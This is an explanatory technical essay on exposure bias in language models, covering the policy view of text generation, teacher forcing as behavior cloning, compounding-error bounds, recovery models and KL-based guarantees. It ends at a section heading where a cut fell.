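# Language models as policies: the gap between the text they are trained on and the text they produce

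## Text generation as a series of decisions

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write, a system draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. After a few steps, the model is continuing text that it partly wrote itself. During most of its training, by contrast, the model predicts the next token in documents that other people wrote, and the earlier tokens are always what those people wrote.

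This mismatch is usually called *exposure bias*, a term from *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) by Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, who expected it to make errors accumulate quickly. The term doesn't imply that the mismatch does much harm, and *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) by Arora, El Asri and colleagues describes an active debate about whether it does.

The problem predates modern language models and is known from imitation learning, the field that trains controllers for cars or robots from recordings of an expert. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, trace the first observation of it to work by Pomerleau in 1989. The field's terms apply to text almost unchanged, and they define the mismatch precisely enough to use in calculations.

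### States, actions and policies

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of step-by-step choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition rule that determines which state follows when someone takes an action in a given state. It usually has a reward as well. For text, let $x$ be the prompt and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ the tokens of the response. Then

$$s_t = (x, y_{<t}), \qquad a_t = y_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = (x, y_{\le t}).$$

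The state, also called the prefix, is the prompt plus everything written so far. The action is the next token, and the transition appends it to the state. If the state is "The capital of France is" and the action is "Paris", the next state is "The capital of France is Paris". In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), a special end-of-sequence token leads to a state where nothing further happens, and any reward arrives with that token.

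This process differs from a robot's in two ways. First, the current text and the chosen token fully determine the next state, so all the randomness comes from the choice of tokens. Second, the state only grows. A model that has written a wrong figure in line two can write a correction in line five, but the wrong figure remains in every later prefix.

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. A language model is a policy when combined with a decoding rule, which uses the network's probabilities to choose each token. The same network gives a deterministic policy under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and a random one under plain sampling. Arora and colleagues keep the decoding rule in their notation for this reason.

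Some work on reinforcement learning treats the whole response as a single action, with the prompt as the only state. *CPGD* (2025) describes both this response-level process and the token-level process, in which each token is an action. The response-level description is legitimate and often convenient, but it has no intermediate states, so it cannot represent a mismatch between prefixes.

### From token probabilities to state distributions

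A complete sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and one that comes from sampling a policy is a rollout. The probability that the policy produces a given response is the product of its token probabilities, as in *Collab* (2025):

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $T$ is the horizon, the number of steps. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8 make a response with probability 0.36. The product shrinks quickly as responses get longer, and a thousand tokens at 0.9 each give about $2 \times 10^{-46}$. Nearly everyone therefore works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

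If one runs a policy many times, some prefixes turn up often and others rarely or never. The state distribution at step $t$, written $d_\pi^t$, gives the probability of each prefix at the moment when the policy picks token $t$. In robotics this can be hard to write down, since many routes lead to the same place. A text prefix has only one route to it, so the formula is short:

$$d_\pi^t(x, y_{<t}) = \rho(x) \prod_{i<t} \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

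where $\rho(x)$ is how often prompt $x$ arrives. Whoever wrote the training text has a state distribution too. Write $q$ for that author's policy and $d_q^t$ for the prefixes it produces. With a large corpus "the author" is a fiction, of course. $q(a \mid s)$ then stands for how often token $a$ follows prefix $s$ across everybody who contributed.

### Who wrote the trajectories

Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differ in many technical ways, but what matters here is whose trajectories the model trains on.

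Pretraining text comes from people who wrote web pages, books and code for their own purposes, and increasingly from other models. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens while preparing the pretraining data for the Trinity models, the largest of which trained on 17 trillion tokens. About 6.5 trillion of these synthetic tokens were rephrasings of web documents, for instance into questions and answers. People supplied the content of these rephrasings, and a model other than the one in training chose the words.

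In supervised fine-tuning, the trajectories are demonstrations, each pairing a prompt with a good response. People write some of these, and stronger models write many. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes the responses itself, a grader scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Training data are *on-policy* if they are sampled from the current model and *off-policy* if they come from anything else. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares off-policy training to watching a chess grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but are played in positions a novice seldom reaches. It compares on-policy reinforcement learning to playing one's own games without a coach. The novice then learns from positions they actually reach, but the only feedback is who won. The source of the samples and the amount of feedback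 per token are separate choices, and the post's method combines the model's own rollouts with a teacher's score for every token.

A response is on-policy only if the current version of the model generated all of it. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that responses from last week's version of a model were on-policy when they were collected but are off-policy now. Scoring them again with a better grader updates the feedback, but the prefixes still come from the old version. Similarly, if a teacher wrote the first 200 tokens and the student writes the next one, the student is acting in a state from the teacher's distribution.

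### Teacher forcing is behavior cloning

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behavior cloning, which treats recordings of the expert as an ordinary supervised dataset. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes a basic form that picks the policy that disagrees with the expert's action least often across the recorded state–action pairs. Other penalties can replace the count of disagreements. One is *log loss*, which assigns each pair $(s, a)$ a penalty of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$. This penalty is near zero when the policy gives the expert's action a high probability and grows without limit as that probability falls to zero.

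Now let the states be prefixes and the actions be the tokens the author wrote. The total penalty for a response is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

the negative logarithm of the product above. This is also the standard loss of language modeling. Training a model to predict each token of a fixed text from the true earlier tokens goes by the name of *teacher forcing*, and Arora and colleagues set out the equivalence: teacher forcing is behavior cloning with log loss. Ordinary pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are both instances of it. What imitation learning has worked out about behavior cloning therefore applies to language models, so long as its assumptions hold for text, and several of the disputes are about exactly that.

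To compare training with deployment one needs a measure of how badly the model matches the author at a single prefix. The usual choice is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

It is the average, over samples from $P$, of how much more probable $P$ makes the sample than $Q$ does, on a logarithmic scale. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. It is zero only when the distributions agree. Suppose $P$ gives two tokens probability 0.5 each, while $Q$ gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then

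$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = 0.5 \log \tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \log \tfrac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51 \text{ nats},$$

whereas $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) \approx 0.37$. The two numbers differ because the samples come from $P$ in one case and from $Q$ in the other. When $P$ is the author or teacher and $Q$ the model, researchers call the first direction forward KL and the second reverse KL.

At a fixed prefix, the expected log loss equals the forward KL plus a term that depends only on the author, the author's own unpredictability. Training cannot change that term, so minimizing one minimizes the other. Dropping it, the training loss is

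$$L_{\text{train}}(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_q^t} \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

and the loss that matters when the model writes by itself is

$$L_{\text{deploy}}(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi^t} \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

The only change is a subscript, $d_\pi^t$ for $d_q^t$. Each expression measures how far the model's next-token choice is from the author's. The first averages over prefixes the author wrote, the second over prefixes the model wrote. Exposure bias, as a definition, is that change of subscript. (Whether $q$ is the right standard in deployment is another matter. A user may want something better than the average author.)

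Song and Zheng note that the source of the prefixes and the direction of the KL are independent choices. One can average the forward KL over the model's own prefixes, as the second formula does, or the reverse KL over the author's prefixes.

### A toy example

Take a language with two tokens, A and B, and responses of exactly three tokens. The author starts with A or B equally often. After a first B the author always writes A, so no response in the data begins BB. Suppose a well-trained model matches the author at every prefix in the data except B, after which it gives a second B probability 0.1. In deployment the model starts with B half the time, so it reaches the prefix BB in $0.5 \times 0.1 = 5\%$ of its rollouts.

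The training loss is easy to work out. The only disagreement comes after B, where the KL is $\log(1/0.9) \approx 0.105$, and the author's text reaches that prefix half the time, which gives 0.053 nats. What the model does after BB does not enter, because $d_q^3(\text{BB}) = 0$. Suppose, however, that the author, on being handed BB, would write A. The deployment loss then depends heavily on the probability that the model happens to give A at that point:

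| Model's probability of A after BB | Training loss (nats) | Deployment loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.087 |
| 0.01 | 0.053 | 0.283 |

No amount of data from this author would distinguish the three models by what they do after BB. More data would still help by lowering the 0.1 probability, so that BB comes up less often. But the softmax function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities never gives a token exactly zero, so plain sampling can still produce BB.

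The example simplifies real models by treating them as lookup tables, with a separate entry for each prefix. A neural network computes all its answers with the same weights, so training on other prefixes also changes what it does after BB, and it may well do something sensible there. It needs to generalize in this way because nearly every long prefix is new, even one that a careful person wrote. Ranzato and colleagues put the number of possible texts at $W^T$ for a vocabulary of $W$ words and length $T$, which is already $10^{40}$ for 10,000 words and a length of ten. The danger lies in prefixes of a *kind* the data lack, such as a proof with an unnoticed false step, where the training loss does not measure whether the network generalizes well.

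The example also relies on knowing what the author would write after BB, which nobody can look up for human text. Arora and colleagues used a language model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text as a stand-in for the author, and any measurement of $L_{\text{deploy}}$ needs a similar substitute.

### Two kinds of gap

The formula for the state distribution has two parts, $\rho(x)$ and the product of token probabilities, and either can change between training and use.

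If $\rho$ changes, the model faces different starting situations, such as new prompts, new tools or a new group of users. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured this with WildChat, a collection of a million real queries to OpenAI models. They split the conversations by date, user group and location, and fine-tuned three mid-sized models on each of 27 slices. GPT-4o then judged each model against one fine-tuned from the same base on the same slice as the test prompts. The models trained on a different slice lost 73% of comparisons on average, and 88% when the slices were different groups of users.

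Those numbers are large, but a lost comparison records only which answer the judge preferred, not by how much. Several OpenAI models wrote the answers, so the slices may differ in their answers as well as their prompts. The design does hold the other gap roughly constant, because both models in each comparison wrote their own responses and so were continuing their own prefixes.

If the product changes, the prefixes will differ from those in training even when the prompts are identical, because the model's earlier choices were not the author's. This is exposure bias in the strict sense, and it is the gap in the toy example, where every response started from the same empty prompt. More rollouts from the same prompts might address this gap directly, while more prompts with fixed responses would not. Song and Zheng describe an experiment that comes close to isolating this effect. A student model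 trained with a teacher's guidance on repeated rollouts from a single mathematics problem approached the performance of training on the full problem set. In another experiment they cite, a larger bank of prompts hurt the student when its initial responses stayed fixed and helped when it kept generating new ones. That comparison rests on single runs with unequal numbers of tokens, so it is suggestive at best.

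The two gaps interact. An unfamiliar prompt makes an odd first sentence more likely, and that sentence then becomes part of the prefix. But closing each one requires different data, and a method that closes one can leave the other unchanged.

### When tools and users write part of the state

So far, the model has written everything after the prompt. When the model is an agent, acting through tools or in conversation, some of that text comes from other sources. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a text adventure game. The model writes "go south", the game answers "You are in front of a garden", and both strings are added to the history from which the model picks its next command. The game keeps a full map that the model never receives. The model conditions on the history, which serves as the state in this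 setting.

An action is now a whole command of many tokens, which the game executes only when the command is complete. If $h_k$ is the history at turn $k$, $a_k$ the command and $o_{k+1}$ the reply, the probability of a session is

$$\rho(x) \prod_{k} \pi(a_k \mid h_k)\, P(o_{k+1} \mid h_k, a_k).$$

The new factor $P$ belongs to the environment. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes trajectories as the joint product of policy and environment. In training, Wang and Ammanabrolu therefore mask the environment's tokens out of the loss, so the model conditions on them but does not learn to produce them.

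Appending is no longer always the right transition either, because some agents compress their memory by dropping or rewriting old text. Song and Zheng warn about training systems that later rebuild the full conversation and score the agent's action against it. The agent chose that action from a shorter history, so the system is scoring it in a state the agent was never in.

When several writers contribute to a text, the kind of gap depends on what caused the unfamiliar text, regardless of who wrote it. If a search tool's output format has changed since training, the model's choices did not cause the unfamiliar text. But if the tool returns an error message because the model called it incorrectly, the message is in the prefix because of the model's choice, even though the tool produced it. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) studies a clear case of the second kind, a system that answers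 a question in several steps by fetching a passage, adding it to the query and searching again. If the system fetches a wrong passage, that passage stays in the query for every later step. A person may have written the passage years earlier, but it is in the query because of the system's mistake.

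## How errors accumulate when a model continues its own text

A policy that agrees with its expert on 99.9% of the expert's states can still do badly when it runs by itself. The first time it departs from the expert, it may reach a state the training data never covered, and the 99.9% figure doesn't measure how it behaves there. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that, in the worst case, the total loss grows with the square of the length of the task.

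### The quadratic bound

Suppose each step of a task costs between 0 and 1, and write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of running policy $\pi$ for $T$ steps. The expert $\pi^*$ takes one definite action in each state. Let $e_t$ be the probability that the cloned policy takes a different action at step $t$, in states drawn from the expert's distribution, and let $e$ be the average of $e_t$ over the $T$ steps. Behavior cloning minimizes $e$, or a smoother substitute such as log loss, and anyone with held-out recordings can estimate it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the theorem as

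$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + eT^2.$$

To see why it holds, follow one rollout up to the policy's first departure. Until then the policy has done what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's states and has paid nothing extra. The chance that the first departure comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $e_t$. Counting that step, $T - t + 1$ steps remain, and each can cost at most 1 more than it would have cost the expert. Adding these up gives

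$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T - t + 1).$$

If the errors are spread evenly, the sum is $eT(T+1)/2$, or roughly half of $eT^2$. Early errors add more to the sum because more steps follow them. The sum is largest, exactly $eT^2$, when all the errors fall on the first step, so that $e_1 = eT$. In *Behavioral Cloning*, a lecture at Heidelberg University, Sokolov (2018) gives a three-state task that reaches this maximum. Of the states the expert visits, the policy errs only in the first, with probability $eT$. That error leads to a state the expert never enters, where the policy always picks the wrong action and incurs the full loss at every step. Its average error on the expert's states is still $e$, so behavior cloning could well have produced this policy.

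If $e = 0.001$ at every step, $T = 100$, and a policy that has departed gets every later step wrong, the probability that it has departed after $t$ steps is $1 - 0.999^t$. Summing this over the hundred steps gives about 4.9 expected bad steps. If each error affected only its own step, the expected number would be 0.1. The theorem's ceiling is 10 because it also allows for unevenly spread errors. At $T = 1{,}000$, the ceiling is 1,000, the total number of steps, so the theorem no longer limits how many can be wrong.

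The square arises because the bound assumes the worst possible performance at every step after the first departure. The theorem cannot give a tighter bound because $e$ measures the policy only on the expert's states. The three models in the toy example, for instance, have the same training loss but behave differently after BB. The bound therefore limits what a low training error can guarantee, but it doesn't predict what a particular policy will do. Later theory removes the square under other assumptions.

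Some learners do behave this way. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a controller that learned to steer in a racing video game from recordings of a person driving. Its error on held-out recordings was close to its training error, so it was not overfitting. It still failed three or four times per lap, and no amount of extra recordings fixed this. A small error took the car towards the edge of the road, where the images were unlike most of those in the recordings, so the controller's next decision was worse.

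In a margin note, Bagnell adds that $T$ in the bound can stand for how long any one mistake can propagate, rather than the number of decisions in the task. If a driver who drifts out of the lane is back in it within twenty decisions, a mistake affects about twenty decisions, regardless of the length of the trip. For text, then, the important quantity is how long a mistake keeps degrading the text that follows.

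An example from Kääriäinen, which Sokolov and Ross et al. both use, is closer to text. A program labels each item in a sequence 0 or 1, and it can see the last label it gave. In the training data, every sequence has the same label throughout, so the program learns to repeat its previous label, but it slips at rate $e$. After one slip, every label is wrong until a second slip undoes the first. With $e = 0.001$ and 100 items, the program gets about 4.7 labels wrong on average. After a slip, it is still following a rule that was right for every sequence in its training data.

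### Excess accumulated error

Arora and colleagues carried the bound over to text and tried to measure where a real model falls between $eT$, where errors do not spread, and $eT^2$. For a penalty at each step they used the KL divergence from the author to the model. In the notation used here, $eT$ is then $L_{\text{train}}$, and the total the model incurs on its own prefixes is $L_{\text{deploy}}$. Their measure, excess accumulated error, is the percentage by which the second exceeds the first over the first $l$ tokens:

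$$\%\text{ExAccErr}(l) = 100 \times \frac{L_{\text{deploy}}(l) - L_{\text{train}}(l)}{L_{\text{train}}(l)}.$$

A value of zero means the model matches the author equally well on its own prefixes and on the author's. The three models in the toy example would score about 1%, 66% and 437%.

In the last of those examples, the third model's deployment loss is 0.283 nats, which exceeds $eT^2$, or $3 \times 0.053 \approx 0.16$ nats. This can happen because the theorem applies only when the loss per step is at most 1, and KL divergence has no upper limit. When the loss for text is measured this way, $eT^2$ is therefore a reference point rather than a bound.

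Their model was the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They gave it 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and it continued each for up to 512 tokens. A copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same articles stood in for the author. They repeated the measurement with several decoding rules. Beam search keeps the five most probable partial texts at each step. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities before sampling, top-k samples only from the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p samples from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to $p$.

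| Decoding rule | Excess accumulated error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 5 texts | 69.7% | 0.81 |
| Greedy | 61.0% | 0.90 |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.94 | 48.7% | 0.22 |
| Plain sampling, temperature 1 | 39.4% | 0.19 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 100 | 35.4% | 0.17 |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 24.8% | 0.16 |
| Human text | – | 0.03 |

(A figure caption in the same paper puts greedy decoding at over 70%, which doesn't match the table.)

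Arora and colleagues report that total error grew almost quadratically with length, and they take this as confirmation of the theory. The shape of the curve may fit, but the total was far below the worst case. If errors grew as $eT^2$ over 500 tokens, the total would be 500 times what it would be without spreading. This model's errors did spread, but an excess of 61% means the total was only about 1.6 times as large.

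Perplexity, the usual score for a language model, does not measure how errors accumulate when a model continues its own text. It is the exponential of the average log loss per token on held-out human text, so every prefix used to compute it was written by a person. It therefore correlates almost perfectly with the per-step error (0.9997). This is nearly true by definition, since the logarithm of perplexity and the per-step error differ only by the author's own unpredictability. Its correlation with the error per token on the model's own prefixes was only 0.40. Perplexity also does not depend on the decoding rule, so it is the same for every row of the table. GPT-2 had a respectable perplexity of 37.5 on these articles, but under greedy decoding it continued a passage about a naval blockade by repeating "The blockade was broken on 23 December by the British and the Americans".

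Arora and colleagues argue that accumulated errors cause such loops. The network and its per-step error are the same in every row of the table, so they conclude that the differences in quality must come from accumulation. The results broadly fit this explanation, apart from the order of the top two rows. But some of the repetition may come from the decoding rule itself. A perfect copy of the author would have zero excess error under any decoding rule, yet under greedy decoding it would always write the single most probable word, which no author does, and the result could still be dull or repetitive.

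The stand-in author is also a weak point because it is another GPT-2, fine-tuned only on ordinary articles. After a prefix that has already repeated a sentence four times, it may well predict a fifth repetition. The measure would then show close agreement even though the text is obviously failing.

### Experiments on self-recovery

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reached a different conclusion in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Neural Language Generation*. They gave a model prefixes from human text and prefixes it had written itself, then scored the text it wrote next. If the model's own prefixes did serious harm, the human ones should have led to clearly better continuations, and the gap should have grown with the length of the prefix. The gap was small and did not grow steadily. Models even returned to normal-looking text after a prefix of shuffled words. He, Zhang and colleagues proposed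 that this ability to recover counteracts exposure bias.

The two designs measure different things, so both findings can be right. Arora et al. compare a model's next-token probabilities with those of a stand-in author and express the result as a share of the per-step error. That share can be large even when the error is small. If a model is 0.2 nats per token from the author on human prefixes, an excess of 40% adds 0.08 nats, which a reader might never notice. He et al. score the finished text. Their method doesn't require knowing what the author would have written after an odd prefix, but it gives full credit to a model that drifts off topic and stays fluent.

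Neither design tests whether a text stays true, which for most uses today matters more than whether it stays fluent. Sampling from GPT-2 at temperature 1.2, for example, had the lowest excess error of all, but its continuation of the same blockade passage was a fluent account of invented events, including General Grant's arrest at a "Battle of Camp Amish".

Arora and colleagues object that He and colleagues relied on an informal definition of exposure bias. They make the same objection to two other papers from 2019, both of which found the effect to be real, so the definition alone does not explain the disagreement.

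### Measurements on distilled models in 2026

Distillation trains a small student model to match a larger teacher. It needs no stand-in author, because the teacher can compute next-token probabilities after any prefix, including a bad one the student has written.

In *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the measure to models that answer questions about images. Their teacher models had seven or eight billion parameters, and their students had at most about two billion. They tested on 1,000 held-out examples with reference responses longer than 100 tokens. For students trained with ordinary fine-tuning or standard distillation, excess error rose quickly and then leveled off at around 30%.

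The leveling off matters more than the 30% figure. If the excess stays at 30%, the total error is about 1.3 times $eT$, so it grows in proportion to length. If the error grew with the square of the length, the percentage excess would keep rising, as it did for GPT-2. Chen and colleagues also describe the gap between the two totals as widening, which is consistent with a plateau in the percentage, because 30% of a growing total also grows.

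They then added a training term that trains the student to match the teacher one step later, after a token the student has sampled. With it, the excess stayed between −10% and 10%. A negative value means the student was closer to the teacher on its own prefixes than on the teacher's, so $eT$ is not a strict floor, just as $eT^2$ is not a strict ceiling. On its own, the new term raised the average score on six benchmarks from 64.3 to 66.4. Removing nearly all the measured exposure bias thus came with a gain of about two points, some of which may be due to the extra guidance from the teacher.

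Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026) found in *DistillLens* that a student model can become less prone to exposure bias without training on its own text. Their method trains the student on fixed responses and makes its middle layers resemble the teacher's. This produced much less excess error than standard distillation. So better training on familiar prefixes can also improve how a model continues unfamiliar ones.

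The student models in these two papers, which include GPT-2, are small and write hundreds of tokens at a time. A leading model writes far more during a long task, so the papers' curves do not cover outputs of that length.

### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, has argued that autoregressive language models, meaning those that write one token after another, are "doomed". Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and nothing ever brings it back. Then the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

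$$P(\text{correct}) = (1 - e)^n,$$

which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the best-known statement of it to a paper LeCun wrote in 2022.

This is the no-recovery model from the worked example, but LeCun's formula gives the probability that the whole answer is right, whereas Ross and Bagnell's bound adds up the time spent off track. With $e = 0.001$, a rollout of 100 steps has a 90.5% chance of never going off track. The average of 4.9 bad steps comes entirely from the other 9.5% of rollouts, which have about 51 bad steps each.

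The formula also gives the length a model can reach at a chosen rate of success. Write $p = 1 - e$ for the chance of getting a step right. Success falls to 50% when $p^n = 0.5$, so

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

A model that gets each step right with probability $p = 0.99$ has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At $p = 0.999$, it has the same chance of completing 693, so making errors ten times rarer allows about ten times as many steps. Requiring a higher chance of success reduces the number of steps. At $p = 0.999$, a model can complete 105 steps with 90% success, but only 10 with 99%.

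If a step is a token, 693 tokens is about a page of text. In late 2026, coding agents routinely produce working software in sessions of 100,000 tokens or more. According to the formula, an agent that succeeds at least half the time at that length makes, on average, no more than one fatal error in about 144,000 tokens. Either fatal errors have become that rare, or the formula leaves something out. We can't tell which from the success rate at a single length, but we can examine the formula's assumptions one at a time.

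### Whether errors are independent

Miranda lists independence among the formula's assumptions, along with a constant error rate. The product form itself needs neither. By the rules of probability, the chance of no error in $n$ steps is always

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is now the chance of an error at step $t$ given that there has been none so far. This holds however strongly the steps depend on each other. The exponential decline requires that $e_t$ not fall much as the text gets longer, and it might. Once a program has its structure and its variable names, many of the remaining tokens follow almost automatically.

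Errors also cluster, because some prompts are harder than others. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with no errors, and half are hard, with an error rate of 0.02 per token. The average rate is 0.01, from which the formula predicts 50% success at 69 tokens and less than 0.1% at 693. The true figures are 62% and 50%, because the easy half always succeeds. In general, using the average error rate makes the formula too pessimistic when prompts differ in difficulty, and more so at greater lengths. On a hard prompt, the chance of success still falls exponentially with length.

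### Whether errors are permanent

The assumption of no recovery matters more. It fits tasks where every token must be right and the model cannot correct earlier ones, such as writing out the product of two long numbers digit by digit with no room for working. It fits most tasks less well. A model that has room to reason can write a wrong intermediate result, correct it and still reach the right answer. Many departures from what an author would have written are not errors, because a question usually has many acceptable answers. The low probability of any one long text, such as $2 \times 10^{-46}$ for a thousand tokens with probability 0.9 each, does not measure how likely the model is to fail.

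The simplest model with recovery has two states, on track and off track. At each step a text that is on track goes off with probability $e$, and one that is off track comes back with probability $r$. In the long run the share of time off track settles where departures and returns balance:

$$\frac{e}{e + r}.$$

With $e = 0.001$ and $r = 0.05$, this is $0.001/0.051$, or about 2%. The share starts at zero, gets close to 2% within a few dozen steps, and stays there. If success depends only on whether the model is on track at the end, the model succeeds about 98% of the time at any length. Under LeCun's formula, with the same $e$, it would succeed 37% of the time at 1,000 tokens and almost never at 10,000.

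The expected numbers of bad steps, all with $e = 0.001$, are:

| Steps | Each error spoils one step | Recovery rate 0.05 | No recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 19 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 196 | 9,001 |

Over ten steps, recovery hardly matters because there has been little time for it, and the totals in the last two columns both grow roughly as the square of the number of steps. Over longer runs, the two columns diverge. With recovery, a mistake lasts 20 steps on average, and the total approaches 20 times the first column. This agrees with Bagnell's margin note that the multiplier is the lifetime of a mistake rather than the length of the task. Kääriäinen's labeling program is the same model with $r = e = 0.001$. Its mistakes last a thousand steps on average, so the total grows roughly as the square for hundreds of steps before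 the share of wrong labels settles at one half.

Differences in the recovery rate may explain why the measurements disagree. Under greedy decoding a loop tends to continue forever, so the recovery rate is close to zero and the excess keeps climbing. Sampling sometimes draws a less likely token that breaks the loop, and Arora and colleagues suggest that this is why sampling did better. The plateau that Chen and colleagues found would make sense if their students' mistakes faded after a while. None of these papers estimated a recovery rate, so this is an interpretation of their curves.

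Treating the recovery rate $r$ as constant is a simplification. Recovery presumably depends on whether the training data contain similar errors followed by good text. Everyday writing is full of small grammatical slips that the author ignores, so a model can learn to continue properly after them. False steps are rarer in published proofs because authors remove them before publication. The recovery rate could therefore be high for grammar and low for mathematics. It might also fall as the model writes more text that depends on the mistake. Experiments that plant errors in the context test this more directly.

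An outside checker can help a system recover from errors that the model can't recover from alone. Miranda's example is Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs and can reject a wrong step so that the system tries again. Suppose each step is right with probability 0.99, the checker catches every error, and the model gets one fresh attempt after an error. Both attempts at a step then fail with probability 0.0001, and the number of steps the system can complete with a 50% chance of success rises from 69 to about 6,900. This calculation assumes that the two attempts are independent, but a model that has misunderstood the problem will often make the same mistake twice.

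Miranda accepts LeCun's algebra and proposes to test its assumptions by plotting success against length for a model working with such a checker, then checking whether the exponential formula or a two-state model fits better. The post reports no results yet. The test will need to account for difficulty, since a mixture of easy and hard problems also flattens the curve, even when no errors are repaired. To distinguish repair from mixed difficulty, one could vary the length of problems while keeping the difficulty of each step the same, or record how often a wrong step is followed by a successful repair.

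## When imitation training keeps errors from growing with length

The quadratic bound starts from a model's average error per step. A language model's training loss is a sum over all the steps of a text, which is more useful because it measures how far the model's complete texts are from the author's.

### From tokens to whole texts

Let $P_q$ be the distribution of complete texts when the author answers the prompts, and $P_\pi$ the distribution when the model does. Because the probability of a text is a product of token probabilities, the KL divergence between the two distributions splits into a sum over tokens. The frequency of the prompts is the same in both and cancels:

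$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_q \,\|\, P_\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_q^t}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) = L_{\text{train}}(\pi).$$

This is the chain rule for KL divergence, and it holds exactly. In the toy example, half of the author's texts begin with BA, compared with 45% of the model's, and the probabilities match for everything else the author writes. The divergence between whole texts is therefore $0.5 \log(0.5/0.45) \approx 0.053$ nats, which equals the token-by-token training loss.

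Pinsker's inequality converts this into a statement about probabilities. The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, and

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P_q, P_\pi) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_q \,\|\, P_\pi)}.$$

Suppose a model's KL divergence from the author is 0.001 nats per token on the author's prefixes, and each proof is 500 tokens long. The total divergence is 0.5 nats, so the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$. If 90% of the author's proofs are correct, at least 40% of the model's are too. We can compute this bound from the model's loss on the author's prefixes alone, even though the model writes its proofs from its own prefixes.

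The limit grows with the square root of the length. At 2,000 tokens it reaches 1, which any two distributions satisfy, so it is no longer informative. If the author always writes the same text for a given prompt, the chance that the model ever departs from that text is at most $1 - e^{-L_{\text{train}}}$, which is a sharper limit. With the same numbers this is 39%, which matches the no-recovery calculation in the previous section.

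A theorem in *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) seems to conflict with this. It states that if a student's error per step is small on the teacher's prefixes, the total variation between their texts grows in the worst case with the square of the length. The chain rule excludes such growth. The proof expands the distance over the student's prefixes, where training gives no control, but the distance can also be expanded over the teacher's prefixes, where the student's error is small. A penalty that accumulates at each step after the student goes wrong can grow with the square of the length.

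### What a small distance does not control

Each of the three models in the toy example has a total variation distance of exactly 0.05 from the author, regardless of what it does after BB. The chain rule limits how often a model reaches prefixes that almost never appear in the data, but it does not constrain what the model does after reaching them.

This matters most when something other than the model produces the prefix, such as when a user pastes in a broken proof. The prompt frequencies canceled in the chain rule only because they were the same on both sides, so the guarantee doesn't extend to prompts that were rare in training.

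The limit is also weak for rare events. If the author does something once in a million texts, a total variation distance of 0.5 still allows the model to do it in half of its texts. A limit of that size therefore can't show that a model rarely does something harmful.

### Learning from a fixed number of demonstrations

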